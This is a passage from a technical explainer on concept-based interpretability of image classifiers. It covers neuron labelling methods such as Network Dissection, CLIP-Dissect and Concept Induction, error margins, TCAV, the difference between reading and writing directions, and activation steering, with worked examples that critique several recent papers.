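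However, testing within classes can create new correlations. Outside TypeA, no train has both a reinforced car and a passenger car, because that would make it a WarTrain. Among these trains, those with a reinforced car therefore never contain a circle, while some of the others do, so a probe that only detected the absence of circles would beat chance at identifying reinforced cars. The analyst has to compare trains that have a reinforced car with other trains that also lack passenger cars.

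The remedy is limited for trivial concepts. WarTrain never occurs outside TypeA, so it can be tested only within TypeA. The alternative there is an EmptyTrain, so any sign of a load is enough to tell the two apart. If a concept occurs in every picture of the class and in no others, neither group has pictures both with and without it to compare, and no probe can separate the concept from the class. In both cases, the analyst can learn more by probing for the parts, such as the double walls and the circle.

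## Naming single neurons

To label a neuron, an analyst collects the pictures that activate it and looks for a concept they share. A probe, by contrast, starts from a concept and tests whether a layer contains it. Neuron labelling is useful when nobody knows which concepts to probe for, because the neuron's activations narrow down the candidates. It is also a convenient preparation for experiments on the network, since switching off one neuron only requires setting one number to zero.

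Naming single neurons works better for some concepts than for others. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's procedure kept 4 activations for WarTrain and 1,107 for PassengerTrain, so an analyst who looked at neurons one at a time might well have come across WarTrain but probably not PassengerTrain. When a concept has no neuron of its own, a probe on the whole layer works better.

### Measuring the overlap

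Bau and colleagues started this line of work in 2017 with Network Dissection. They used Broden, a collection of pictures in which people had marked the areas that show each colour, texture, material, part, object or scene. For each filter, the method keeps the places where the activation map is highest and compares them with the areas marked for each concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

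$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of pixels, across all pictures, where the filter is strongly active, and $C$ is the set of pixels marked with the concept. Suppose a filter is active on 300 pixels, people have marked 500 pixels as "wheel", and 200 pixels are in both sets. The union has 600 pixels, so the IoU is 200/600, or about 0.33. The filter is named after the concept with the highest IoU.

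*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a smaller example that shows why the score divides by the union. Six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron fires (exceeds its threshold) only for the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Firing pictures that show the concept | Concept pictures that make the neuron fire | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
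| cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

The IoU penalises labels that are too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that detects pets, and labels that are too narrow, such as "dogs". Looking only at the pictures that make the neuron fire wouldn't reveal the first error, and looking only at pictures of the concept wouldn't reveal the second.

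Marking pixels is slow, and Network Dissection can only choose among concepts that somebody has marked. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2023, works with any collection of pictures and any list of words. CLIP scores how well each word fits each picture. The method then picks the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations across the pictures, with a correction for words that fit almost everything. The names depend on CLIP, a network that is itself hard to explain.

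### Concept Induction

Concept Induction searches for the name by logical deduction. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, applied it to a ResNet50V2 network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, street and skyscraper, with about 86% accuracy. They labelled the 64 neurons of its last hidden layer as follows:

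1. Run 1,370 pictures with object annotations through the network and find the neuron's highest activation.
2. Put the pictures that reach at least 80% of this maximum into a positive set $P$, and those at or below 20% into a negative set $N$. Ignore the rest.
3. Link the annotated objects to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, wherever the names match exactly.
4. Search for an expression $E$ that applies to the pictures in $P$ and not to those in $N$.
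5. Collect up to 200 new pictures from Google Images with the label as the search term, and run 80% of them through the network. The label counts as confirmed if at least 80% of these pictures activate the neuron.
6. Use the remaining pictures to test whether the neuron's activations are significantly higher for this label than for pictures of the other labels.

If $K$ is the hierarchy together with the annotations, a perfect expression satisfies $K \models E(p)$ for every picture $p$ in $P$ and $K \not\models E(n)$ for every $n$ in $N$. Because the search works by deduction, it can use general classes that no annotator wrote down. If the hierarchy lists night tables under furniture, a picture with a night table also counts as a picture with furniture. An expression can also join classes with "and", as in "shower stall and cistern". When no expression is perfect, the program ranks the candidates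 by coverage:

$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|\{p \in P : K \models E(p)\}| + |\{n \in N : K \not\models E(n)\}|}{|P \cup N|}$$

An expression can easily get a high score on this measure when $N$ is much larger than $P$. Suppose there are 10 positive and 190 negative pictures. An expression that fits 8 of the positives and 10 of the negatives gets (8 + 180) / 200 = 0.94, while one that fits no pictures gets 190 / 200 = 0.95. This may be why all the labels in the study had a coverage above 0.96, including "paper towels, jar", for which none of the new pictures activated the neuron. The new pictures are therefore a better test of a label than its coverage.

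For neuron 1, the search returned "crosswalk". Of 186 new crosswalk pictures, 165 (89%) activated the neuron, compared with 29% of the pictures for other labels. "Activated" means any output above zero, a lenient criterion. Of the 47 crosswalk pictures held back for the statistical test, 43 activated the neuron, with a mean activation of 4.17, compared with 0.67 for the other pictures. Most of the crosswalk pictures that failed to activate it were computer graphics, which were not in the network's training data.

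Dalal and colleagues compared three ways of finding labels for neurons. Two of them were CLIP-Dissect, used with the 20,000 most common English words, and GPT-4, which was given the object annotations of positive and negative pictures and prompted to name what set the positives apart. Fourteen of the 64 neurons never fired, which left 50 to label.

| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Different labels among these | Confirmed neurons that passed the statistical test |
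|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 25 |

The paper ranks Concept Induction first because it produced the largest number of different labels, although GPT-4 did better by number of neurons. The labels themselves are better evidence for Concept Induction than either count. Seven of the eight confirmed CLIP-Dissect labels, and many of GPT-4's, explain little because they nearly repeat one of the network's classes, such as "bathroom" or "highways". Most of the Concept Induction labels name things one might find in a scene, such as a night table or a shower stall.

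Neuron 1 still has two plausible labels. CLIP-Dissect labeled it "restaurants", but the new pictures showed that this label was wrong. GPT-4 labeled it "Street Scene", and 92% of street scenes activated it, against 30% of other pictures. The label "crosswalk" fits about as well. Pictures of streets without crosswalks could be used to decide between the two, but searching for each label's name doesn't provide a controlled set of such pictures.

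*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, March 2026) applied the same procedure to an InceptionV3 network trained on ten kinds of scene from the SUN2012 collection. It confirmed labels for 32 of the network's 64 neurons, 29 of which also passed the statistical test. The method therefore isn't tied to one network or dataset, though both studies used scene classifiers and came from the same research group. Six of the 32 neurons share the label "snowy mountain", which is one of the ten classes. Another is labelled "broccoli, cheese", and 94% of the new pictures for that label activated it. Since the network was trained on scenes such as bathrooms, highways and mountains, this neuron probably responds to something else in those pictures. On the held-back pictures, only 20 per label, the activation rate of five confirmed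 neurons fell below 80%.

A layer may encode a concept even when the neuron labeled with it fails the test. Dalal and colleagues also trained linear probes on all 64 activations for 69 concepts from Concept Induction, whether or not the neuron test had confirmed them. The probes averaged 92% accuracy, and only one concept fell below 80%. Most of these concepts are apparently readable from the layer even though few have a neuron that responds to them reliably.

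### High recall, low precision

The 80% criterion measures recall, the share of pictures with the concept that make the neuron fire. It doesn't measure precision, the share of firings that occur on pictures with the concept. Neuron 43 in the ADE20K network is labeled "central reservation", the strip between the two directions of a highway. It fires for 96% of pictures that show one and 85% of pictures that don't, so firing alone is very weak evidence of a central reservation. The neuron also passed the statistical test, because its activations are higher on average for pictures with central reservations.

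Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, therefore give each label an error margin, which is the share of pictures without the concept that activate the neuron above a given level. In the 2026 article, Dalal and colleagues list these margins for pictures from Google and for 1,050 pictures from ADE20K. The training pictures also came from ADE20K. They paid people to complete the ADE20K annotations. The table gives the margins for two neurons.

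| The neuron has to exceed | Central reservation, Google | Central reservation, ADE20K | Crosswalk, Google | Crosswalk, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 44.9% | 28.2% | 21.5% |
| 20% of its maximum | 58.0% | 34.3% | 6.8% | 16.4% |
| 40% of its maximum | 19.7% | 14.9% | 1.5% | 9.8% |
| 60% of its maximum | 2.9% | 3.8% | 0.5% | 2.9% |

A higher threshold removes most false alarms, but it must also miss some pictures that show the concept. The published margins are accompanied by recall at the lowest threshold only, so a reader can't tell how many more of these pictures a higher threshold misses.

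The paper also misinterprets its margins. A margin is a share of the pictures without the concept, but by Bayes' rule the share of detections that are wrong also depends on how common the concept is. The paper is therefore wrong to infer from the 12.4% margin for the label "buffet" that at most about 12.4% of detections are wrong.

At the lowest threshold, the crosswalk neuron has a recall of 89% and a margin of 28%. If 100 of 1,000 pictures show a crosswalk, the neuron fires for about 89 of those 100 and about 254 of the other 900, so 74% of its 343 firings are wrong. If half of the pictures showed a crosswalk, 24% would be wrong. To read a firing as "there is a crosswalk", one needs the recall, the margin and an estimate of how common crosswalks are.

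Combining neurons improves precision, but it is a step back towards reading the layer as a whole. One of the skyscraper neurons fires for 99% of skyscraper pictures and 55% of others. When it is combined with three more neurons that respond to skyscrapers, all four fire for 81% of skyscraper pictures and 13% of others. If a tenth of the pictures show skyscrapers, requiring all four to fire raises precision from 17% to 41% but misses nearly a fifth of the skyscrapers.

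Dalal and colleagues conclude that the margins measured on Google pictures hold or even improve on ADE20K, which is true of many concepts at the low thresholds. At the highest threshold, however, the ADE20K margin was larger for 11 of the 23 concepts they count as confirmed, and for crosswalks it was larger at every threshold except the lowest. Analysts who want to rely on a margin should measure it on the kind of pictures the classifier will be used on.

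### Testing the tests

Oikarinen and colleagues ran two sanity checks on 18 scores, including those used for most published neuron labels, to see which can detect a bad label. In the missing labels test, they deleted the concept's label from a random half of the pictures that have it. In the extra labels test, they added the label to pictures that lack the concept. Either change makes a good label much worse, so its score should drop.

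Most scores failed at least one check. For example, the share of concept pictures that activate the neuron fails because it stays at 100% when half of the pets lose the label "pet", since every picture that keeps the label still activates the pet neuron. The IoU falls to about 0.5. Only five scores passed both checks: IoU, the F1 score, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Oikarinen and colleagues treat passing as a minimum requirement, not proof that a score is good.

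These results count against both tests in Concept Induction. Its 80% criterion uses the score that failed in the pet example. (Oikarinen and colleagues call this score "precision" because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activation, while Dalal and colleagues call it "recall" because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept.) The statistical test compares the ranks of activations, and its statistic is a rescaled ROC AUC, another score that failed. An F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, would remedy this and can be computed from the same pictures. With 100 crosswalks among 1,000 pictures, the crosswalk neuron would get an F1 score of 0.40.

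Another way to check a label is to generate pictures from it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, first discard neurons without a clear preference, meaning those with a small ratio of 99th-percentile to median activation. For each remaining neuron, they take the 20 pictures with the highest activations, crop them to the most active region and group similar crops. CLIP proposes two names for each group. An image generator then draws pictures from each name, and the researchers measure the activation rate, which is the share of generated pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary pictures do. This threshold is far stricter than counting any output above zero. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, CLIP proposed both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Their activation rates were 26% and 98% respectively, so the researchers kept only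 the second name.

On a ResNet-50, labels from this method reached an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 45% for Network Dissection. The comparison favours the new method because Ji and colleagues drop labels with below-average rates and recompute the average over the rest. Without the verification step, the average was 73%. On satellite pictures, which look unlike most of what the generator produces, the full method reached 75%.

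The activation rate also has the weakness that the missing labels test exposes. Generated pictures of dogs would activate a pet neuron every time, so the label "dog" would pass even though it is too narrow. Catching this would require also generating pictures of related concepts, such as cats and bears, and checking which ones don't activate the neuron.

### Neurons that respond to an absence

All these methods look for something that the activating pictures contain, but a neuron can also respond to the absence of something. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to a picture lowers the neuron's activation. This requires only a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept and some other input that keeps the activation up when the concept is missing.

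A RuralTrain, for example, must have an empty wagon and no long one. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(2e - 3l)$, where $e$ is 1 if an earlier neuron has detected an empty wagon and $l$ is 1 if another has detected a long wagon. A train with an empty wagon and no long one gives 2. Adding a long wagon brings the sum to −1, which ReLU turns into 0. An analyst who studied only the pictures with the highest activations would name the neuron "empty wagon" and miss that a long wagon suppresses it. Looking at the zeros wouldn't reveal this either, because a train with neither kind of wagon also gives 0. Only the values before ReLU, −1 and 0, distinguish the train with both kinds of wagon from the train with neither.

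Hesse and colleagues therefore searched for the picture patches that make this earlier value lowest. To test whether such patches suppress a neuron, they pasted them into a corner of each of the 100 pictures that activated the neuron most. They averaged the results over all neurons or filters in a late layer of networks trained on ImageNet.

| Patch pasted into the picture | Mean activation, VGG19 | Mean activation, ResNet-50 |
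|---|---|---|
| none | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The random patches show that damage to the picture accounts for only a small part of the drop. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer but went in the same direction. The researchers also tested an older method by Mu and Andreas, which gives neurons logical labels that can include "not". Patches showing the negated concept lowered the activation no more than random patches did. Such a label means only that the neuron's activation and the concept don't overlap in the pictures, which is also true of many concepts that have no effect on the neuron.

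In the examples Hesse and colleagues examined, the suppressing patches often came from similar classes. One filter important for recognising Border Collies responded to features of that breed and was suppressed by features of Leonbergers. They haven't measured how common this pattern is, but it makes sense for a network that has to separate more than a hundred breeds of dog.

Ignoring absences can leave a bias in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a network to distinguish benign from malignant skin lesions after adding a colourful patch to every benign training picture. When they moved the patches to the malignant pictures, the network got only 2% right on average. An existing correction penalises the network during training for using the patch as evidence for "benign". The corrected network still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch, apparently because it kept treating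 a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". Penalising both uses of the patch raised this to 43%. On pictures without patches, the network was as accurate as one trained without the bias (81%), and Hesse and colleagues conclude that the correction removed the bias. However, a good part of it seems to have remained, since 43% is well below the 77% of malignant lesions that the unbiased network recognised.

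### One neuron, several concepts

A single label can't be right for a polysemantic neuron, which responds to unrelated things. A well-known example in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers disagree about why such neurons exist, and the reason affects whether labelling neurons is worthwhile.

The leading explanation for why one neuron responds to several features is superposition, the assumption behind sparse autoencoders. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* defines a feature as a property the network detects, and superposition as representing more features than the activation space has dimensions. For example, two neurons could represent three features as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These features interfere, since a later neuron that measures the first direction gets −0.5 when only the second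 feature is present. If the features rarely occur together, ReLU removes most of this interference, and the network can still use all three. But the first neuron then helps represent all three features, and which features share it is largely an accident. On this view, one should look for the directions that represent features rather than try to name single neurons.

The same post explains that a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. Two neurons could represent just two features, in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). There are enough neurons for both features, and the features don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features because neither direction lines up with a single neuron.

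Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, challenges the superposition account and argues that most neurons were understandable all along. Cammarata had helped find the example that made superposition famous, a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. Later layers were supposed to recover the car feature from that combination, but according to the essay, nothing in the network does so, and nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

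For the essay's main experiment, Cammarata retrained the same network, InceptionV1, with architectural improvements that others had developed to help deep layers learn. The size and training data stayed the same. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes are also mostly interpretable. Neurons in the smaller versions cover broader concepts, such as cars of many kinds, whereas superposition would predict more mixtures of unrelated concepts. Cammarata thinks that most of the remaining mixtures grow out of one original concept during training. In a language model, for example, a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

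This is strong evidence that crowding isn't the only cause of messy neurons, because the messy and clean networks had the same number of neurons for the same task. It is weaker evidence about other classifiers, because the figure of 99% to 100% comes from one retrained network. The result also shows that architecture matters, so an analyst explaining an existing network must still check its neurons. The essay presents its claims as a working hypothesis and notes that such percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single thing.

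The error margins show how much the first of these choices matters. The central reservation neuron fires for 85% of unrelated Google pictures if any output above zero counts, but for only 3% if the output must exceed 60% of its maximum. A label may therefore describe a neuron's strong activations well and its weak ones badly, so a useful label includes the activation level above which it applies. For neurons that respond strongly to several things, Ji and colleagues' grouping step allows one label per group. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) goes further by splitting the neuron itself into separate features, according to the parts of the network that activate it.

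### Background concepts in crop classifiers

A crop disease classifier should respond to the plants, but the background can be informative too. Noyan (2022) found that a model given only eight background pixels could classify images from PlantVillage, a popular collection of leaf photographs, with 49% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for guessing. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) cite this result in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* and use Concept Induction to identify what hidden neurons respond to in such backgrounds.

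Their study, from November 2026, covers four network designs and five datasets. The networks had learned from whole pictures, and the researchers then showed them patches of 20 × 20 pixels from the four corners and the centre, most of which contain little or no plant. Nobody has annotated objects in such patches, so a program took 338 measurements of each one, covering edges, texture, brightness and similar properties. It divided the range of each measurement into intervals and recorded each patch's intervals in an ontology. The search for an expression then ran much as before, using strongly activating patches as positive examples and weakly activating ones as negative examples.

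A label from this procedure might be a range of values, such as 0.105 to 0.150, for the response to a certain Gabor filter, which measures stripes of a given width and direction. The range is precise, but few people could recognise it in a picture. Such labels are concepts only in a loose sense, and someone would have to translate them into words such as "coarse soil" before a farmer could use them.

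To validate a label, Dalal and colleagues required a significant difference on patches they had kept out of the search. They also required a minimum effect size, which means that in at least about two out of three comparisons, a random patch that fits the label activates the neuron more than a random patch that doesn't. Of 48,013 pairings of a neuron with a family of measurements, 13,164 (27%) passed. Edge measurements passed most often (65%), followed by Gabor filters (61%). The average pass rate fell from 40% in the middle layers to 27% in later layers and 12% in the deepest ones.

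Part of that fall comes from the study's design. The researchers asked a language model which measurements to test in which layers, so they tested edges and Gabor filters only in the middle layers. Tamura features, which describe texture as people perceive it, were the only strong family tested at all three depths, and they declined less steeply, from 55% to 47% to 34%. Deep neurons may also respond to the background in ways that measurements of edges and texture can't capture.

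If the validated labels revealed the bias, datasets on which the networks exploit the background more should have more of them. They don't:

| Dataset | Accuracy on patches | Accuracy of guessing | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 91.1% | 50.0% | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 70.2% | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 33.6% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 16.9% | 9.1% | 40.5% |
| Oxford-102 (flowers) | 1.7% | 1.0% | 28.0% |

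The patch accuracies are an imperfect measure of bias, because a network can beat uniform guessing by favouring the most common class. A simpler reason to expect no match is that a neuron that responds to edges will respond to the edges of pebbles whether or not pebbles help to tell the classes apart. A validated label is therefore evidence only that the neuron represents a property of the background. The researchers did favour neurons whose activations rose or fell with the network's confidence, but that is also a correlation. They write that their associations don't establish which features influence the classification, and they propose changing or removing the background features to see whether the predictions change.

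## Testing whether the classifier uses a concept

A probe or a neuron label may identify a signal that the network's later layers don't use. To check, a researcher can calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the class score, or actually change the activations and observe the output. The calculation is quick and covers a whole class of images at once, but changing the activations gives stronger evidence.

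### Sensitivity to a small change

The best-known calculation is TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which Kim and colleagues presented at a conference in 2018. It starts from a concept's CAV $v$, the direction that a linear probe finds in layer $l$. Moving the activations $f_l(x)$ a distance $\varepsilon$ along $v$ changes the score for class $k$. Dividing that change by $\varepsilon$, for ever smaller steps, gives the sensitivity:

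$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \varepsilon v\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast the class score rises with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures $X_k$ that have a positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

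Suppose a layer has two neurons and the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1) for one zebra picture, the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If the gradient is (−1, 0.5) for another, the sensitivity is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures with positive sensitivity, so if 82 of 100 have it, the score is 0.82.

The TCAV score does not measure the size of the effect. If the sensitivity were 0.01 for 70 of 100 pictures and −2 for the other 30, the score would be 0.70, even though the average sensitivity would be −0.59.

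A high score can also arise by chance. Each class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so its gradient with respect to them is the same for every picture. Almost any direction in that layer therefore scores exactly 0 or 1, even if it is unrelated to any concept. So analysts also train probes on randomly labelled pictures and compute TCAV scores for the resulting directions. Swapping the two random labels reverses the direction, so these scores average about 0.5, but they can vary widely.

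A t-test is usually used to compare the scores of several CAVs for the concept, each trained on a different sample of pictures, with the scores of the random directions. Suppose 50 random directions average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and 20 CAVs for a concept average 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.06. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level. But the test only compares averages, so a weak result can be significant. In this example, about a third of the random directions would score 0.56 or more.

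### Dermatologists' concepts

*On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020) applies TCAV to a network that sorts close-up photographs of skin into naevi (moles), melanomas and seborrheic keratoses (benign growths). The network came from the seven-network entry that detected melanoma best in a 2017 competition. The concepts were signs that dermatologists look for, such as a pigment network, which is a grid of brown lines. An even grid usually indicates a harmless mole, while an uneven one can be a clue to melanoma. Another concept, the blue-whitish veil, is a structureless bluish patch under a whitish haze. It comes closest to a trivial concept, since an earlier study rated it the most useful single indicator of melanoma. No single colour indicates a diagnosis, so the researchers tested "three or more colours" instead.

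Lucieri and colleagues trained 20 CAVs per concept and compared them with 50 random directions. With concept labels from a collection of 823 pictures, the results matched the medical literature closely. Even pigment networks, regular streaks, and regular dots and globules raised the score for naevus. Uneven networks, irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, and the veil lowered it. For melanoma, every sign had the opposite effect. They conclude that the network uses disease-related concepts much as dermatologists do.

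The probes may partly detect the diagnosis rather than the concept, a simpler explanation that fits these results equally well. All 823 concept pictures showed either a melanoma or a naevus, so a probe for irregular streaks may have learned partly to separate the two diagnoses. Moving the activations towards "melanoma" raises the melanoma score whether or not the network uses streaks. The directions may also simply lead away from naevi, which would explain why seborrheic keratosis gave nearly the same pattern as melanoma despite being absent from the concept pictures. Lucieri and colleagues instead point to medical evidence that some of the same structures occur in seborrheic keratoses.

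The random directions cannot resolve this, because random labels are unrelated to the diagnosis. A better control would balance each probe's training images for diagnosis.

### Reading and writing directions

A CAV can point the wrong way even when the example pictures are well balanced. The direction that best reads a concept from a layer generally differs from the direction in which the activations move when the concept appears. Suppose a layer with two neurons has the activations

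$$a = c\,(1, 0) + d\,(1, 1)$$

where $c$ is the amount of the concept, say stripes, and $d$ is a distractor, meaning anything else that varies, say brightness. The first neuron outputs $c + d$ and the second outputs $d$. To recover $c$, a probe has to subtract the second activation from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). It then reads stripes perfectly. But when a picture gains one unit of stripes at the same brightness, the activations move along (1, 0).

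Now let the class score be $a_1 + 2a_2$, which has the gradient (1, 2). The sensitivity is 1 along (1, 0) but 1 − 2 = −1 along the probe's weights, (1, −1). The value of 1 is correct because the class score equals $c + 3d$, so an extra unit of stripes raises it by 1. A step along the probe's weights adds two units of stripes but also removes one unit of brightness, which changes the class score by 2 − 3 = −1. TCAV would therefore give stripes a score of 0, even though they raise the class score in every picture.

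The probe's weights have to cancel the distractor, so the probe's direction depends on it. If brightness moved the activations along (1, 2), the probe's weights would be (1, −0.5) and the sensitivity would be 0, although stripes would matter as much as before. Haufe and colleagues made this argument for brain imaging in 2014, and *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) applied it to neural networks.

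Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, estimate the writing direction from the covariance between the activations and the concept label $t$:

$$s = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}$$

For a yes-or-no label, this direction points from the average activations without the concept to the average activations with it. In the example, using the amount $c$ as the label gives (1, 0) if stripes and brightness are unrelated. If brightness rises by half a unit for every unit of stripes, the formula gives (1.5, 0.5) and a sensitivity of 2.5, because it attributes part of brightness's effect to stripes. The formula removes the influence of distractors only if they are unrelated to the concept, so the example pictures still have to be balanced for related ones.

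Pahde and colleagues checked the two kinds of direction by making pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept, such as a skin photograph with and without a timestamp. The difference between each pair's activation vectors gave the true writing direction. The difference of averages aligned with it better than the probe's direction did in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on three datasets. The probe was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it, which it was trained to do.

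Pahde and colleagues then ran TCAV on a dataset of artificial birds for which the right answer was known. Each of the ten classes is defined by a single part, such as a particular beak or wing, while the other parts vary at random. The defining part serves as the concept, since a network has to use it to classify the birds correctly. They measured how far the TCAV score was from 0.5, so the best possible result was a distance of 0.5. The difference of averages reached this value on all three networks. The probes reached it only on ResNet18, and for VGG16 the sensitivity to a defining wing was negative. The measure is lenient because it ignores whether the score is above or below 0.5, so a TCAV score of 0 for a defining part would count as perfect.

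The choice of direction also matters when repairing a classifier. Pahde and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on skin pictures in which timestamps appeared only on melanomas, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on its sensitivity to the timestamp. On test pictures that all had a timestamp, the original network was 54% accurate. Fine-tuning raised this to 59% when the penalty used the direction from a common type of linear probe, and to 73% when it used the difference of averages. However, the second repair reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 84% to 76%, so it probably also removed some useful information.

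In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) learn each concept's reading and writing directions together, without concept labels. Each reading direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the writing directions of all the other concepts, so that a change in another concept does not affect the reading. They also refine the covariance formula by estimating a concept's direction only from image patches that contain the concept. A patch that shows a car usually shows no tree, so a car direction estimated from a mixed set of patches would partly reflect the absence of trees.

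The method also uses the later layers to find concepts that the network relies on. It shifts the activations to the point where every concept detector's output is ambiguous, and favours directions that make the class prediction as uncertain as possible after this shift. This assumes that when all the concepts are ambiguous, the class prediction should be too.

Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the method on artificial activations with three concepts and three classes, each class defined by a different pair of concepts. Each concept is non-trivial because it occurs in two classes. The method found all three concepts and recovered their writing directions almost perfectly. The data followed the model's assumptions, so the result shows that the method works when those assumptions hold. Doumanoglou and colleagues report that, on real networks, their directions were often easier to interpret than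 those from the kind of factorisation that CRAFT uses.

### Erasing, masking and adding

A derivative measures the response to an extremely small change, and a network may respond differently to a realistic one. For example, suppose a class score is $\text{ReLU}(r + p - 1)$, where $r$ is the signal for a reinforced car and $p$ the signal for a passenger car. With $r = 0$ and $p = 0.8$, the score is 0 and stays there when $r$ increases slightly, so the sensitivity is 0. Raising $r$ to 1 increases the score to 0.8. In an intervention, the researcher makes the full change and reruns the later layers.

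With a reading direction $w$ and a writing direction $s$, scaled so that $w \cdot s = 1$, one can set the amount of a concept to any target value $t$:

$$a' = a + (t - w \cdot a)\,s$$

The probe measures how much of the concept is present, and the writing direction determines how to change it. In the example with stripes and brightness, a picture with $c = 2$ and $d = 1$ has the activations (3, 1) and a class score of 5. There are two ways to erase the stripes:

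| | Activations | Stripes | Brightness | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Erased along the writing direction | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Erased along the probe's direction | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The probe detects no stripes after either change. However, only the first preserves brightness, and only its result, a fall of 2, equals the contribution of the stripes. An analyst who checks an erasure only by rerunning the probe would not notice the difference.

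In a real network, the reading for an absent concept is rarely zero. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore take the target from other pictures, for example the average reading among pictures without the concept. Setting the target to the average among pictures with the concept adds it instead of removing it.

Masking replaces whole channels and needs no direction. In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) train a small additional network to predict concepts from a classifier's activations, then rank the channels in each layer by their importance for a given concept. They replace the 20 most important channels one at a time with the layer's mean activation and plot how far the class score falls. The area under this curve is the concept's contribution, which is negative if the score rises. Masking is simple, but a channel that helps to represent stripes may also help to represent grass, and masking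 it removes both. The mean is also computed across all the layer's channels, so it may be a very unusual value for the channel being masked.

### Steering towards a different sex or age

*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, September 2026) examined a vision transformer that recognises individual gorillas in pictures from the wild. Two concepts, sex and age group, were almost equally easy to read from the network, but an intervention affected them differently. The network turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers, called an embedding, rather than assigning it a class, and training brings the embeddings of the same animal close together. Linear probes reached a ROC AUC of 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for adult versus young on gorillas that were in neither the network's training data nor the probes'.

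The researchers then steered the network by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations at the ninth layer and running the remaining layers. For each picture, they found the five nearest pictures of other gorillas and noted which gorilla appeared most often. At a strength of 16, steering changed this gorilla from one of the same sex as the gorilla pictured to one of the opposite sex for 24% of the pictures, compared with less than 4% for random directions of the same strength.

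Age was much harder to steer. The effect became substantial only at strengths that pushed many embeddings far from those of ordinary pictures. Nolting and colleagues found that gorillas with the same age label form tighter clusters, so a steered picture tends to leave its cluster without reaching another. These tight clusters suggest that age influences the embedding considerably, so the weak result doesn't establish that the network ignores age. The experiment may have been unable to change age cleanly.

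The choice of direction may also have contributed to the failure. Nolting and colleagues steered along the probe's weights, which form a reading direction. They had also computed the difference of averages, which was worse for reading sex (ROC AUC 0.77), but they did not steer along it. It was worth testing too, because Pahde and colleagues' results suggest that a direction that is worse for reading can be better for writing.

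The result for sex is further limited because the lookup excluded pictures of the same gorilla, which lie so close together that steering could hardly have separated them. The experiment therefore showed that sex affects which other gorilla looks most similar, which is not quite the network's actual task. The direction may also partly encode the presence of an infant, since heatmaps for the probe highlighted the infant in some pictures of nursing females. If so, the steering changed that too.

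### Activations that no picture produces

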